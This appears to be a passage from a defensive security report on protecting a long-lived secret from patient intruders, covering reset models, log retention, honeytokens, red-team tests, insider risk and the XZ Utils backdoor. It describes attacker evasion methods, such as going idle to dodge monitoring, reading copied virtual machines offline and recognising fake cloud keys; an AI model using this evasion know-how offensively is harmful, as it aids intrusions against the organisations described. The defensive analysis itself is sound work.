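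*FlipLeakage*, by Farhang and Grossklags, extends FlipIt, the game in which a defender and a key thief make hidden moves, to resets that don't fully work. The attacker takes over a system gradually, benefits from the part already taken, and starts again immediately after each reset. The attacker keeps a fraction α of the control gained before the reset, so a reset is perfect when α is 0 and does nothing when α is 1. Data that has already leaked stays with the attacker.

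The defender has to choose how often to reset without knowing α, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. In one example, a full takeover takes 3.3 months on average. If a reset is as bad for the defender as losing the system for 6 days, the defender should reset about every 26 days. If it is as bad as a 12-day loss, the best interval is about 44 days, and if it is as bad as a 21-day loss, the defender does better to stop resetting. The defender should also stop resetting if the attacker is fast enough.

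This advice to stop resetting makes sense only if the defender is weighing hours of control against the cost of resets, as the model assumes. An owner who stops leaves the attacker in control permanently. For the ten-year file, the laboratory would do better to make resets cheaper or to slow the attacker by closing entry points.

The model also understates what a patient attacker can gain from incomplete removal. When a takeover takes longer than the interval between resets, the formula has the attacker reach the same level just before every reset, whatever the value of α. In a real network, progress might accumulate from one round to the next. Let δ be the interval between resets and t the time a full takeover would take from nothing. If the attacker advances at a constant rate and keeps a fraction α each time, the level just before a reset settles at

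δ ÷ [(1 − α) × t],

up to a maximum of 1. With resets every 30 days and a takeover time of 100 days, a perfect reset holds the attacker to 30 percent of the system. If the attacker keeps half of the progress, the level rises to 60 percent, and if the attacker keeps 70 percent, it approaches complete control. To hold that last attacker to 30 percent, the laboratory would have to reset every 9 days. A more thorough reset can therefore be worth several quick ones.

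### Moving-target defence

Even after a reset removes every hidden program, the attacker still knows how the network was set up. Moving-target defence is meant to make that knowledge useless by changing details of the system, such as network addresses, the arrangement of programs in memory, or the software itself.

*Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015), written for Sandia National Laboratories, evaluates this defense using another extension of FlipIt. The defender has two moves. A "take" recovers control of the system but leaves the attacker's knowledge intact, so the next attack is quicker. A "morph" costs more, but it recovers control and makes the attacker start learning again.

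Their formulas show how large the difference can be. Suppose a first attack takes 100 days on average, an attack by someone who already knows the system takes 10, and the defender makes a move every 30 days. The attacker controls the system 68 percent of the time if every move is a take, 31 percent if every fourth move is a morph, and 14 percent if every move is a morph.

The comparison changes once it includes the defender's costs. Jones and colleagues asked how cheaply a defender could make attacking unprofitable, with and without morphs. In a large share of the settings they tried, morphs added nothing. Where morphs did help, the best policy often switched abruptly from never using them to using them as often as possible. The share of settings in which morphs helped also shrank as attacks became cheaper. This is discouraging for anyone defending against a state-backed group, which may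 hardly care what an attack costs. Jones and colleagues stress, though, that the model isn't calibrated to real incidents.

Some forms of the defence are weak for the simpler reason that each change cancels only the attacker's list of wrong guesses, as with yearly password changes. Many computers place programs at random positions in memory, so that an attacker has to guess where they are. Jones and colleagues cite a proof that changing the positions after every wrong guess at most doubles the attacker's work. With 10,000 possible positions that never change, an attacker who crosses off wrong guesses needs about 5,000 guesses on average. If the positions change after every wrong guess, the average is 10,000.

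They also cite evidence that moving-target defence is more effective against attacks that must proceed in steps, which is consistent with the arithmetic for layered defences. The laboratory should use it on the route to the isolated network, where each stage of an attack depends on what the attacker learned in the previous one, but should expect little benefit from it against guessing.

### The cost of frequent rebuilding

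If the laboratory has 300 servers and each takes three hours of staff time to rebuild and test, one round takes 900 hours. Monthly rebuilding would occupy about six people full time. Rebuilding only the 20 machines that form the three layers each month would take 720 hours a year, and the other servers could be rebuilt yearly. Automation reduces staff time further, but an intruder who alters the master copy used for rebuilds gets a foothold on every machine at the next rebuild. The laboratory should therefore keep that copy offline and have a second person check each change to it.

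Rebuilding only after an attack would use fewer resources. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) compares the two policies in a model with three states: normal, under attack and failed. The defender always knows the current state. A reset always works before the system fails, but only with some probability afterward.

Suppose an attack begins on 1 percent of normal days, and each day of attack has a 10 percent chance of making the system fail. Attacks cost nothing until then. If a reset always works, waiting for a failure before resetting costs about 9 percent less in the long run than resetting as soon as an attack begins, because the defender resets less often. But if a reset after a failure works only half the time, and each day of continued failure costs as much as ten resets, waiting costs about eleven times as much as resetting as soon as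 an attack begins.

The second case applies to the ten-year file. Rebuilding a machine can't make a stolen file secret again, so the laboratory has to rebuild before the theft. Unlike Kreidl's defender, it can't see when an attack begins, and an intruder like Velvet Ant may give no sign for years. The laboratory therefore has to rebuild on a fixed schedule, often for the few machines an intruder would go through to reach the file and less often for all others.

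## Keeping logs, searching for hidden access and testing detection

Between scheduled rebuilds, the laboratory can remove only the intruders it finds. The discovery rate is the chance per month that somebody finds a hidden intruder. If this chance is q and stays the same, an intruder lasts n months with probability

(1 − q)^n.

| Discovery rate per month | Average time to discovery | Chance of lasting one year | Five years | Ten years |
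|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 42 years | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| 2% | 4.2 years | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| 10% | 10 months | 28% | 0.2% | 0.0003% |

Waiting is therefore dangerous for the attacker only where the discovery rate is high enough. In Axelrod and Iliev's dice example, a completely patient attacker who can lose unused access only through discovery should strike at once if the discovery rate is 10 percent. If the rate is 2 percent, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 3, and if it is 0.2 percent, for stakes of at least 5.

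An intruder can lower the risk of discovery by going idle, because most monitoring reacts only to activity. Suppose the chance of discovery is 10 percent in a month when the intruder is active and 0.2 percent in an idle month. An intruder who is active one month a year has a 28 percent chance of remaining undiscovered for ten years, while one who is always active has almost no chance. If the laboratory raised only the idle-month rate, to 3 percent, the first intruder's chance would fall from 28 percent to about 1 percent.

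### Checks that work on an idle intruder

Even when nobody is using them, most footholds leave something in the network, such as an altered program, an extra account or an added line in a start-up script. The laboratory can find these by examining what is on its machines rather than what the machines are doing.

An integrity check compares programs and settings with known-good copies to find alterations, as in the eviction procedure above. A scan of backups looks for the same alterations in older copies of a machine, which an intruder may not be able to reach. A full inventory finds machines that both checks would otherwise miss.

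An integrity check that covers 95 percent of the machines never finds an intruder on the other 5 percent, however often the laboratory repeats it. Some footholds, such as a stolen password kept on a computer elsewhere, also leave no file in the laboratory's network for a check to find. The laboratory can remove that foothold only by changing the password.

### BRICKSTORM

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of intrusions that exploited gaps in all of these checks. Google's threat-intelligence group and its Mandiant investigators had worked on the cases, at US law firms, technology companies, and software and outsourcing providers, since March 2025. They attribute the intrusions to UNC5221, a group with suspected links to China, and to closely related groups.

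BRICKSTORM is a backdoor for appliances such as firewalls and the servers that manage virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Most appliances can't run ordinary security software, and organisations often leave them out of their inventories and central logs. Intruders using BRICKSTORM went undetected for 393 days on average.

In at least two cases, the attackers used a management server to copy virtual machines that held passwords, such as domain controllers. They read the files from the copies without switching them on, so the security software inside never ran. In one log that Google published, they deleted the copy less than half an hour after they started making it.

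In many cases, the victim's logs had expired before the investigators arrived, so the investigators couldn't tell how the intruders had got in. Evicting intruders is less reliable when the entry point is unknown, because the owner can't be sure of having closed it.

One victim had already begun its investigation when the intruders installed another copy of BRICKSTORM on an internal management server. Its timer kept it from contacting its controllers until a fixed date months ahead. Unlike the infections that revealed Velvet Ant's return within days, a program with a timer could stay silent until the defenders stopped watching closely.

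The laboratory can't know how long such a timer runs, so it should check or rebuild the machines instead of waiting for an alarm. It can also set a fixed rule to detect the program when it activates. According to Yoder and colleagues, an appliance's management address should normally contact the internet only to download updates and send crash reports to the manufacturer.

In several cases, investigators found BRICKSTORM in backup images after the intruders had removed it from the live machines. Some organisations discovered their intrusions by searching their backups with YARA rules, patterns that describe a family of malicious files.

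Google recommends starting any search with an inventory. Staff list the appliances that every organisation has, ask each department about specialised ones, and then scan the network for live addresses that are missing from the security software's reports. The scan can find forgotten equipment, such as the unfinished load balancer that Velvet Ant used, but only if the equipment is switched on during the scan.

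### How long to keep logs

Ninety days is a common minimum for keeping logs. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions says that CIS Controls, a set of security practices, recommends it and that US defence contractors who handle certain sensitive information are required to meet it. Jackson's *IT log and Record Retention* gives the example of a healthcare organisation that has 90 days of cloud records and discovers an attack that began four months earlier, so the records miss roughly the first month.

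US civilian agencies used to have to keep logs for much longer. *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) known as M-21-31, required them to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. They had to keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours.

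OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), or M-26-14, replaced that memorandum on 22 May 2026. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts can use searchable logs immediately, while retrievable logs may first require steps such as copying them from an archive. OMB explains that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

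| Minimum | Total retention | Missing from a 393-day intrusion | Missing from a five-year intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common 90-day rule | 90 days | First 303 days | First 4 years and 9 months |
| M-21-31, rescinded | 30 months | Nothing | First 2 years and 6 months |
| M-26-14, current | 12 months | First 28 days | First 4 years |

The 28 days missing under the current rule matter more than their number suggests, because they include the break-in.

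M-26-14 is also inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its baseline is six months, but its "Advanced" level requires only three. Agencies must reach that level within 320 days of CISA publishing its accompanying guidance. *CISA’s Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) gives the publication date as 20 August 2026, which puts the deadline in July 2027. Both periods are minimums, so an organisation with a ten-year secret can keep its logs for longer.

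#### What to keep longest

The laboratory doesn't have to keep everything for ten years. The volumes in the table are invented but plausible, and the table again assumes that disks cost $20 per terabyte.

| Record | Volume per day | Volume in ten years | Cost of disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, new accounts and changes of access rights | 50 megabytes | 0.18 terabytes | About $4 |
| Summaries of network connections | 5 gigabytes | 18 terabytes | About $370 |
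| All detailed logs | 200 gigabytes | 730 terabytes | About $15,000 |
| Full copy of traffic averaging 1 gigabit per second | 10.8 terabytes | 39,000 terabytes | About $790,000 |

The cheapest records are among the most useful for reconstructing a long intrusion, since they can show which account someone used, when and from where. The laboratory should keep the records in the first two rows for the full ten years, together with records of software changes and copied virtual machines. It could keep the detailed logs for two or three years and full traffic for a few days.

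Storage that analysts can search quickly costs much more than the disks alone. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* summarises the agency's advice to decide which logs must be searchable, which need only be retrievable and which must be immutable (impossible to alter). CISA also advises against keeping the only durable copy in an analysis platform, because processing logs on arrival can discard details that an investigator needs later. For the same reason, it treats the output of AI tools as derived data that can't replace the original record.

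Intruders tamper with logs, as Volt Typhoon did, so the laboratory should immediately send a copy of each record to a separate server that can add entries but not change or delete them. It should also raise an alarm when a machine stops sending records. These copies don't help if the machine never writes the record, as with the altered login programs in Operation Highland, so the laboratory also needs connection records from the network.

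#### Privacy limits

Login records show when each person starts work, takes a break or falls ill, so they are personal data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows an organisation to keep such data only for as long as it needs them. Tech Jacks Solutions describes this limit as being in direct tension with keeping logs for a long time for security. The law sets no fixed retention period for logs, so the laboratory has to justify the period it chooses.

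Keeping logs for ten years is easier to justify for the accounts and servers that can reach the secret file than for every employee's web browsing. The laboratory can replace names in older logs with codes and require two people to approve any look-up of a name. This also protects the laboratory, because an intruder could use ten years of login records to learn the staff's routines.

### Searching old records again

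Keeping logs for years is most useful when staff search them more than once. On the day of a break-in, nobody may know that an address belongs to an attacker. If another victim publishes that address three years later, the laboratory can search its old connection records for it.

Keeping old logs reduces the benefit of going idle, because an intruder who stops today can't undo last year's activity. Suppose an intruder is active for a month and then idle for five years, with a 0.2 percent chance of being discovered in each idle month. Each month also brings a 1 percent chance that somebody publishes a sign matching the early activity, and the laboratory searches its logs for every new sign. The intruder has an 86 percent chance of staying undiscovered for the five years if the laboratory deletes its logs after 90 days, and a 49 percent chance if it keeps them.

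Yoder and colleagues found no BRICKSTORM sample or control address that the intruders had used against more than one victim, so searching for another victim's addresses would have found nothing. They recommend searching for behaviour instead, such as an appliance logging in to a Windows computer or somebody copying a domain controller. The laboratory should save each search as a program and run it on all its records, old and new.

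Searching old records also produces false matches. At 50 million connections a day, ten years of summaries contain about 180 billion entries. If a sign of intrusion matches one innocent connection in a billion, each search for it returns about 180 false matches. An internet address may also have had a different owner eight years ago. Analysts can start with matches on the few servers that lead to the secret file.

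Staff will rarely run a full search if it requires three weeks of copying from an archive, so the laboratory should run and time a search of all ten years of logs at least once a year. Reading 18 terabytes of connection summaries takes about two and a half hours if they are split among ten disks that each read 200 megabytes a second.

### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a false credential or file that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The laboratory could leave a password for a non-existent administrator in a script, or put a file called "signing key backup" on a server. Any use of either sets off an alarm, however slowly the attacker works.

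Suppose an intruder can find 100 credentials, 20 of which are honeytokens (false credentials that trigger an alarm when used), and can't tell which are false. Using one at random carries a 20 percent risk of an alarm, and using ten different ones carries a risk of about 90 percent. Spreading the ten attempts over ten years doesn't reduce this risk. But honeytokens can't expose an intruder who stays idle.

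False accounts are particularly useful against thefts of account databases, such as those by Volt Typhoon. The thief can crack the stolen passwords on another computer, out of the laboratory's sight, but the laboratory can detect a login attempt that uses a false account's password. Honeywords extend this idea to real accounts. They are several decoy passwords stored beside the true one. If an account has 19 convincing decoys, a thief who tries one of the 20 passwords at random has a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm.

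Das and Kundu (2025), in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, report that no major login platform has adopted honeywords since Juels and Rivest proposed them in 2013. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) identifies a conflict in choosing the decoy passwords. If they resemble the real password, an attacker who never stole the database may guess one and cause a false alarm, but if they don't, a thief who knows the user's passwords from other sites may recognise the real one.

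#### Evidence that decoys work

The best evidence comes from experiments with decoy computers, which work on the same principle. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) summarises several. In one, a team of three professional testers who did not know about the decoys attacked a real research network. Decoys made up 19 percent of the machines on one part of the network but attracted 83 percent of the attempted exploits.

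A larger experiment, the Tularosa Study, observed more than 130 professionals on a test network. When decoys were present, every participant set off a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine. Ferguson-Walter warns that the short time limit probably made participants less cautious, and there were no defenders to punish mistakes. The result therefore applies better to an attacker in a hurry than to a patient one.

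The last phase of the three-person experiment is more relevant to patient attackers. After the testers read the decoy system's user guide, they avoided detection by using slower, older methods and sending no packets on the network. Ferguson-Walter counts the delay as a success for the defender, but like any delay control, it helps only if someone uses the extra time.

An experiment with false records in *WiP* (2024) had a similarly strong result. Students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by improperly passing loan requests to a private lender. When false requests made up 20 percent of the list, the researchers detected every loan the students diverted. But the students had little reason to look for fakes in a short game, and an intruder may have months to do so.

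Trials of cyber deception by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have had positive results so far, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*, which also warns of a false sense of security. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90 percent of organisations prefer not to reveal that they use decoys, although there is evidence that attackers become less confident when they know decoys are in use.

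#### How attackers recognise them

Some honeytokens are easy to identify without triggering them. Ayrey (2024), in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off*, explains how a scanning tool recognises fake Amazon cloud keys from a popular free service. Each key's identifier reveals the account it belongs to, and the tool has a list of the service's accounts. Ayrey notes that the provider's paid and self-hosted versions are protected from this. Files that send a signal when opened may fail to send it if the thief reads them offline.

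False credentials should also fit their surroundings. In *PHANTOM*, Weinberg (2026) compared 32 credentials made from general templates with 32 that used an organisation's own names and systems. Simulated scanners had an average 39 percent chance of flagging the template credentials, compared with 13 percent for the tailored ones. This is weak evidence, because the scoring rewarded the details that Weinberg's method adds and used a formula instead of human judges.

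A patient intruder can also watch which accounts staff use and become suspicious of one that nobody has used for a year. The laboratory can have a program use the false account regularly from one protected machine, and set an alarm for any use from elsewhere. The laboratory should also replace its honeytokens periodically, since an intruder or a departing employee may have learned which ones are false.

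### SILENTSHIELD

A security team can have good logs and alarms and still miss an intruder, so the laboratory has to test the whole process. In 2023, CISA ran an exercise called SILENTSHIELD at a large US civilian agency. CISA's red team, testers who imitate attackers, did not warn the agency's defenders.

The team entered through an unpatched web server and, separately, through a phishing message. It found a former employee's list of passwords on an open file share. The passwords for two powerful accounts on the list had not changed in more than eight years, so a thief who had copied them eight years earlier could still have used them. The team eventually controlled the agency's whole Windows network and reached a second organisation through it.

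After five months, the team told the agency's security centre about the exercise. By then the team had switched to more varied and often cruder tools to attract attention. A fault in one of them had sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon without causing alarm. Three more months of joint work followed. The intrusion could have lasted longer than five months, because the testers ended it themselves.

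Some staff had seen parts of the intrusion. Security software had caught several of the red team's tools, including the first phishing program, but staff didn't always read its alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange traffic without telling the security centre. The red team noticed the investigation and reinstalled its program under a different file path with a new control address.

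CISA found that the agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days and had moved some important data to cold storage without analysing it. Analysts trusted file dates that the red team had changed, and they relied on signs of known tools. They wrote rules to detect one of the team's programs and found several similar ones, but missed the six other toolsets the team was using.

The exercise covered one agency, so it can't show how common these faults are. But most of them involve people and procedures, and a test of the detection software alone would have missed them.

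### What a test of some weeks can't show

Rules that the European Union adopted in February 2025 under DORA, its law on the digital resilience of financial firms, require the active red-team phase of some tests to last at least 12 weeks. The rules apply to large banks, exchanges and other firms that regulators select.

Testers can find many weaknesses in 12 weeks, but that is too short to measure the discovery rate, the chance that defenders discover an intruder in a given month. If the rate is 2 percent, defenders have a 5 percent chance of finding the testers within 12 weeks, and if it is 10 percent, they have a 25 percent chance. The testers will most likely go unnoticed in both cases, even though a real intruder's chance of lasting five years would be 30 percent at the lower rate and 0.2 percent at the higher.

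A short test also ends before some controls have had time to fail. In week 12, logs kept for 90 days still include the first day, a slowly shifting baseline has hardly moved, and a backdoor with a six-month timer hasn't activated. The test also can't show whether a foothold survives the next yearly rebuild.

The European Union rules partly address this problem by letting the firm give a "leg-up", or help, to testers who can't get further, for example because they lack time. The laboratory could give its testers a five-year-old copy of the account database, or administrator access to one firewall, so that the test starts where a patient attacker might be after several years.

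### Testing with recorded data

The laboratory can test its detectors against years of slow attack in a few hours by adding a simulated attack to recorded data:

1. Copy at least five years of records, such as daily downloads and logins, and leave the originals unchanged.
2. Add an attack that starts on a random date, for example 10 megabytes of extra downloads a day, one wrong code per account per day, or one login a month with a stolen password.
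3. Run the detector day by day. Let it update its baseline and lose expired logs exactly as it would have done at the time.
4. Note the date of the first alarm that the attack causes, and how much the attacker has taken by then.
5. Repeat with other starting dates and speeds, and also run the detector on the unchanged records to count its false alarms.

The useful measurements are the share of attacks detected within the ten-year horizon, the typical time to detection, the data lost by then and the number of false alarms a year. If an attack causes no alarm in five years of records, the laboratory should report it as "undetected after five years", not as permanently undetectable.

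The results can also reveal errors in the formulas. A CUSUM tuned to detect a theft of 100 megabytes a day should do so in about 18 days. If it takes 60 days on the recorded data, either real downloads vary more than the laboratory assumed or busy days come in longer runs.

Two hundred starting dates within the same five years aren't 200 independent tests, because they share the same holidays and projects. As with a frozen reference, the records may already include a real theft. Replaying data also doesn't show whether anyone would respond to an alarm, so the laboratory should send some of the simulated alarms to the staff on duty without telling them the alarms are simulated.

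### Planting harmless footholds

The laboratory can measure the discovery rate by hiding harmless footholds in its live network and timing how long staff take to find them. These could include an extra accepted key whose private half no longer exists, an unexplained account that can't log in, an inert program that starts with the machine, and a small computer missing from the inventory. Some should do nothing, and others should contact an internal test server once a month.

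Two people outside the security team should keep a list of the footholds planted to test detection. Staff must treat each foothold they find as real until these two confirm that it is a test, because otherwise staff may dismiss an intruder's foothold as part of the exercise.

The European Union rules on cleanup require testers to remove their backdoors, set dates on which their tools stop working, and plan for backups that could restore the tools. Planning for backups matters more in a test that lasts for years, since many backups will contain the tools.

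Suppose the laboratory plants 20 footholds on ordinary servers and 20 on appliances, and counts how many staff have found after a year.

| Location | Found within a year | Discovery rate per month | Chance of lasting five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 14 of 20 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Appliances | 2 of 20 | 0.9% | 59% |
| Both together | 16 of 40 | 4.2% | 8% |

The combined figure is misleading because an intruder can choose where to hide, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did. The laboratory should judge itself by the 59 percent figure and improve its checks on appliances first. The rates are rough estimates because each group had only 20 footholds. If staff had found none of the 20 on appliances, the laboratory could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the monthly discovery rate there was below about 1.2 percent.

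For each foothold found, the laboratory should record which check revealed it, how long a person took to act on it, and whether the investigation led to any of the others. It should also count how many footholds survive each scheduled rebuild. If 4 of 20 survive, the rebuild leaves about a fifth of an intruder's footholds in place, which gives a rough value for the fraction α that the defender in FlipLeakage has to guess.

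## Employees and software contributors who earn trust before acting

Searching for altered programs and extra accounts won't expose an intruder whom the laboratory has hired. A planted employee has a legitimate account and can do the job well for years before misusing that access once. Outside programmers who write software that the laboratory installs can do the same. Organisations usually judge such people by their record, assuming that a dishonest person would have done something wrong by now.

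### What a clean record proves

Suppose 5 of the laboratory's 5,000 staff are planted, so the chance that any one of them is dishonest is 1 in 1,000. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing someone's record:

odds after = odds before × Pr(record if dishonest) ÷ Pr(record if honest).

Suppose also that 1 percent of honest staff do something suspicious in any given year, by accident or bad luck. About 90 percent of them then have a clean record after ten years. If planted staff behave exactly like honest ones, about 90 percent of them do too. The chance that someone with a clean record was planted is therefore still 1 in 1,000, and it would be the same after thirty years.

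The record becomes informative only if dishonest people sometimes slip.

| Planted employee | Chance of a visible slip per year | Chance that someone with ten clean years is planted |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves exactly like honest staff | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Slips occasionally | 5% | About 1 in 1,500 |
| Is in a hurry | 50% | About 1 in 925,000 |

A clean record is therefore excellent evidence that an employee is not a hurried thief, but almost no evidence that they are not a patient one. If four of the five planted staff were in a hurry and one was patient, ten clean years would reduce the chance that an employee with a clean record was planted to about 1 in 5,000. More clean years would hardly reduce it further, because the patient one would still have a clean record.

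Meanwhile, the laboratory will probably have given the person more access. If an employee can do 20 times as much damage after ten years as on the first day, and the chance that they are dishonest has fallen only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500, the expected damage is about 13 times higher.

Fraud statistics are consistent with this. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) analyses 2,402 cases of people who defrauded their own employers. About 55 percent of them had worked there for five years or less, but the median loss rose from $50,000 for those in their first year to $200,000 for those with more than ten years' service. Long-serving staff are also more likely to be senior, so the figures can't separate the effect of trust from that of rank. They also cover only discovered frauds.

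### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public e-mails and code records to reconstruct how somebody using the name Jia Tan gained control of the project.

Tan sent a first patch, which was harmless, in October 2021, and useful ones followed. In April 2022 someone using the name "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work, and in May a "Dennis Ens" joined in. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Kumar and Ens kept pressing for a new maintainer, and by the end of the month Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer. Tan was adding code directly by December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan, as co-maintainer,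 no longer needed anyone's approval.

Several people who supported Tan used e-mail addresses that appear nowhere else on the internet, so these people were probably invented. Inventing them would have been a mistake, because Tan's patches looked like an honest programmer's and an honest programmer has no need for fake supporters. The evidence would have been weak at the time, though, because many real people write from new addresses.

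On 23 February 2024, after 28 months of preparation, Tan hid a malicious program inside compressed test files, which reviewers don't normally read. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils. Its release archive contained an altered build script that extracted the hidden program and added it to the finished software. On Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, the OpenSSH login server indirectly loads part of XZ Utils, so the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

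The XZ Utils backdoor lasted 34 days before it was publicly exposed. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes noticing that logins on a Debian test system used too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, and a memory-checking tool reported errors. Freund, who was not a security researcher, traced both problems to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March. By then the altered versions had reached mostly pre-release systems.

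The extra half-second came from the backdoor's slow search through memory for the functions it needed. A faster version might have gone undetected for much longer, so the quick discovery is weak evidence of how long the next such backdoor would survive.

Tan may also have been rushed, despite the long preparation. In late January, developers of another Linux component mentioned plans that would stop OpenSSH from loading XZ Utils. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that this brought the attack forward. If so, developers who suspected nothing hurried a patient attacker by planning a routine change, much as replacing a server can end a long intrusion.

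### Records that change hands

An attacker can also buy a good record. In about 2015, a team in India began building a collection of plugins, which add features to WordPress websites. anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* (2026) reports that the team sold the business on a public marketplace in early 2025 for a six-figure sum. The buyer's first change to the code, that August, added a backdoor and described it as a compatibility check. The backdoor lay idle for eight months, and in April 2026 it began inserting spam visible only to Google's search crawler. The plugins had about 400,000 installations, according to InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026).

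WordPress.org closed all 31 plugins within a day and forced an update that disabled the backdoor but did not remove the spam code already in the websites' settings files. WordPress.org had no procedure for reviewing a change of owner and did not notify users of one. The buyer therefore took over a reputation that others had spent ten years earning before they left.

Browser extensions have the same weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* covers an investigation by the security firm Koi. In mid-2024, an update to five extensions with 300,000 users made them fetch and run new code from the attackers every hour. Infosecurity Magazine says the extensions had behaved normally since 2018, although The Hacker News (2025) says this of only three. Koi blames the extension stores for examining software only when a developer submits it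 and trusting it afterward.

### Workers with false identities

North Korean IT workers make a trial period useless in another way. They take remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, mostly to earn money for their government. Helpers in the country where the workers claim to live receive the company laptops and keep them online. In July 2025, a US court sentenced one helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that got workers jobs at more than 300 US companies.

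These workers want the wages, so they have a strong reason to do the job well, and an employer can't tell who they are from the quality of their work. A background check doesn't help if the identity is stolen, because the check covers the real owner's history.

The laboratory can instead set a fixed rule that nobody gets an account until a member of staff has met the person, checked an identity document, and handed over the laptop and hardware key. An impostor could still send a local stand-in to one meeting. Regular meetings with close colleagues would make that harder, as would the yearly in-person re-registration for accounts that can reach the secret file.

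### Two-person approval

Two-person approval is a fixed rule that a sensitive action takes effect only after a second person has examined and accepted it. If the laboratory picks the second person at random, each of the five planted employees has only about a 1 in 1,250 chance of getting one of the other four as approver.

The approver also has to notice what is wrong. In February 2024, a change to XZ Utils disabled a security feature through a tiny typo in a test program. The records list Collin as having accepted the change, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* suggests that he probably missed the typo. No reviewer could have read the compressed test files, so the laboratory should reject any file that its staff can't read or regenerate from something readable.

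Suppose an approver overlooks a well-hidden change one time in ten. An insider who tries once a year, and whose failures all pass as honest mistakes, has a 65 percent chance of succeeding within ten years. If the insider loses the right to make changes after the first failure, the chance stays at 10 percent. The laboratory can't treat every typing error as an attack, but it should permanently record rejected changes and investigate when the same person submits a second one that would have weakened security.

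Two accounts may also belong to one person, so approval by both guarantees little in a project where nobody has met. In June 2023, a "Hans Jansen" contributed the XZ Utils change that the backdoor later relied on. Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the altered version, and has no other presence online.

Real accomplices can also defeat two-person approval. In 49 percent of ACFE's cases, two or more people worked together, and the median loss was $324,000 with three or more people, compared with $55,000 for one person alone. Many of the accomplices were suppliers or customers, who couldn't have approved anything, so the 49 percent figure is not an estimate of how often two-person approval would fail. In 19 percent of cases, the main weakness was that somebody overrode an existing control. The laboratory's systems should therefore enforce the second approval, even for the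 director.

### Limits on what a record can unlock

Promotion usually widens access, but the laboratory can set limits that apply regardless of length of service. It could limit each account to 1 gigabyte of the secret file over the account's lifetime, unless two other people extend the limit. A researcher with a perfect twenty-year record could then take 0.1 percent of the file alone, and 25 researchers working together could take 2.5 percent.

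Access should also end when the need for it does. Voss, in *The Package That Reads Your Keys*, describes an incident in June 2026 in which one account republished 144 software packages within 88 minutes. The account belonged to a contributor whose publishing rights had been granted long before and never withdrawn. If rights expire every year unless somebody renews them, an old track record doesn't give anyone access by default. When outside software changes owner, the laboratory should disregard its track record and examine the next update as if it came from a stranger.

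### Building software from its source

Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into the program that people install. This step is called a build, and it is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source gets exactly the same program. Several independent parties can then build the program and compare results, and a difference shows that somebody has altered one of the copies. This check does not depend on the publisher's reputation.

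Rebuilding the program and comparing the results would not have been enough to catch the XZ Utils backdoor. Andres Freund, who discovered the backdoor, found that one essential line was in the release archives but not in the public source repository, where other programmers could have seen it. Anyone who built the program from the altered archive would have got the same backdoored result. Release archives normally contain some files that the repository doesn't, so a difference between the two wasn't suspicious in itself.

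If builders had started from the XZ Utils repository, which lacked the altered script, the program hidden in the test files would have stayed inert. Arch Linux switched to building from the repository on the day Freund reported the backdoor to Linux distributors, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change two days later. An attacker could still put the script in the repository, but others might read it there.

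The laboratory could also wait before installing new versions. A 60-day wait would have avoided the XZ Utils backdoor, but not the WordPress one, which lay idle for eight months. Waiting helps only if somebody else examines the software in the meantime. It also postpones security fixes, so the laboratory should install urgent fixes immediately and delay only other updates.

### Compulsory leave

Banks have long guarded against trusted insiders by requiring staff in sensitive positions to take time away from their duties, even when no one is under suspicion. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996, revised October 2025), which is not a statute, tells banks to make these absences at least two consecutive weeks long. A post on the forum BankersOnline quotes a similar policy from the examination manual of the FDIC, another US bank regulator.

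Mandatory leave is meant to expose embezzlement, most of which requires the embezzler to be constantly present to alter records, answer awkward questions and move money to cover the gaps. The employee must therefore have no electronic access during the leave, and someone else must do their daily work. The leave must also last long enough for all pending transactions to clear.

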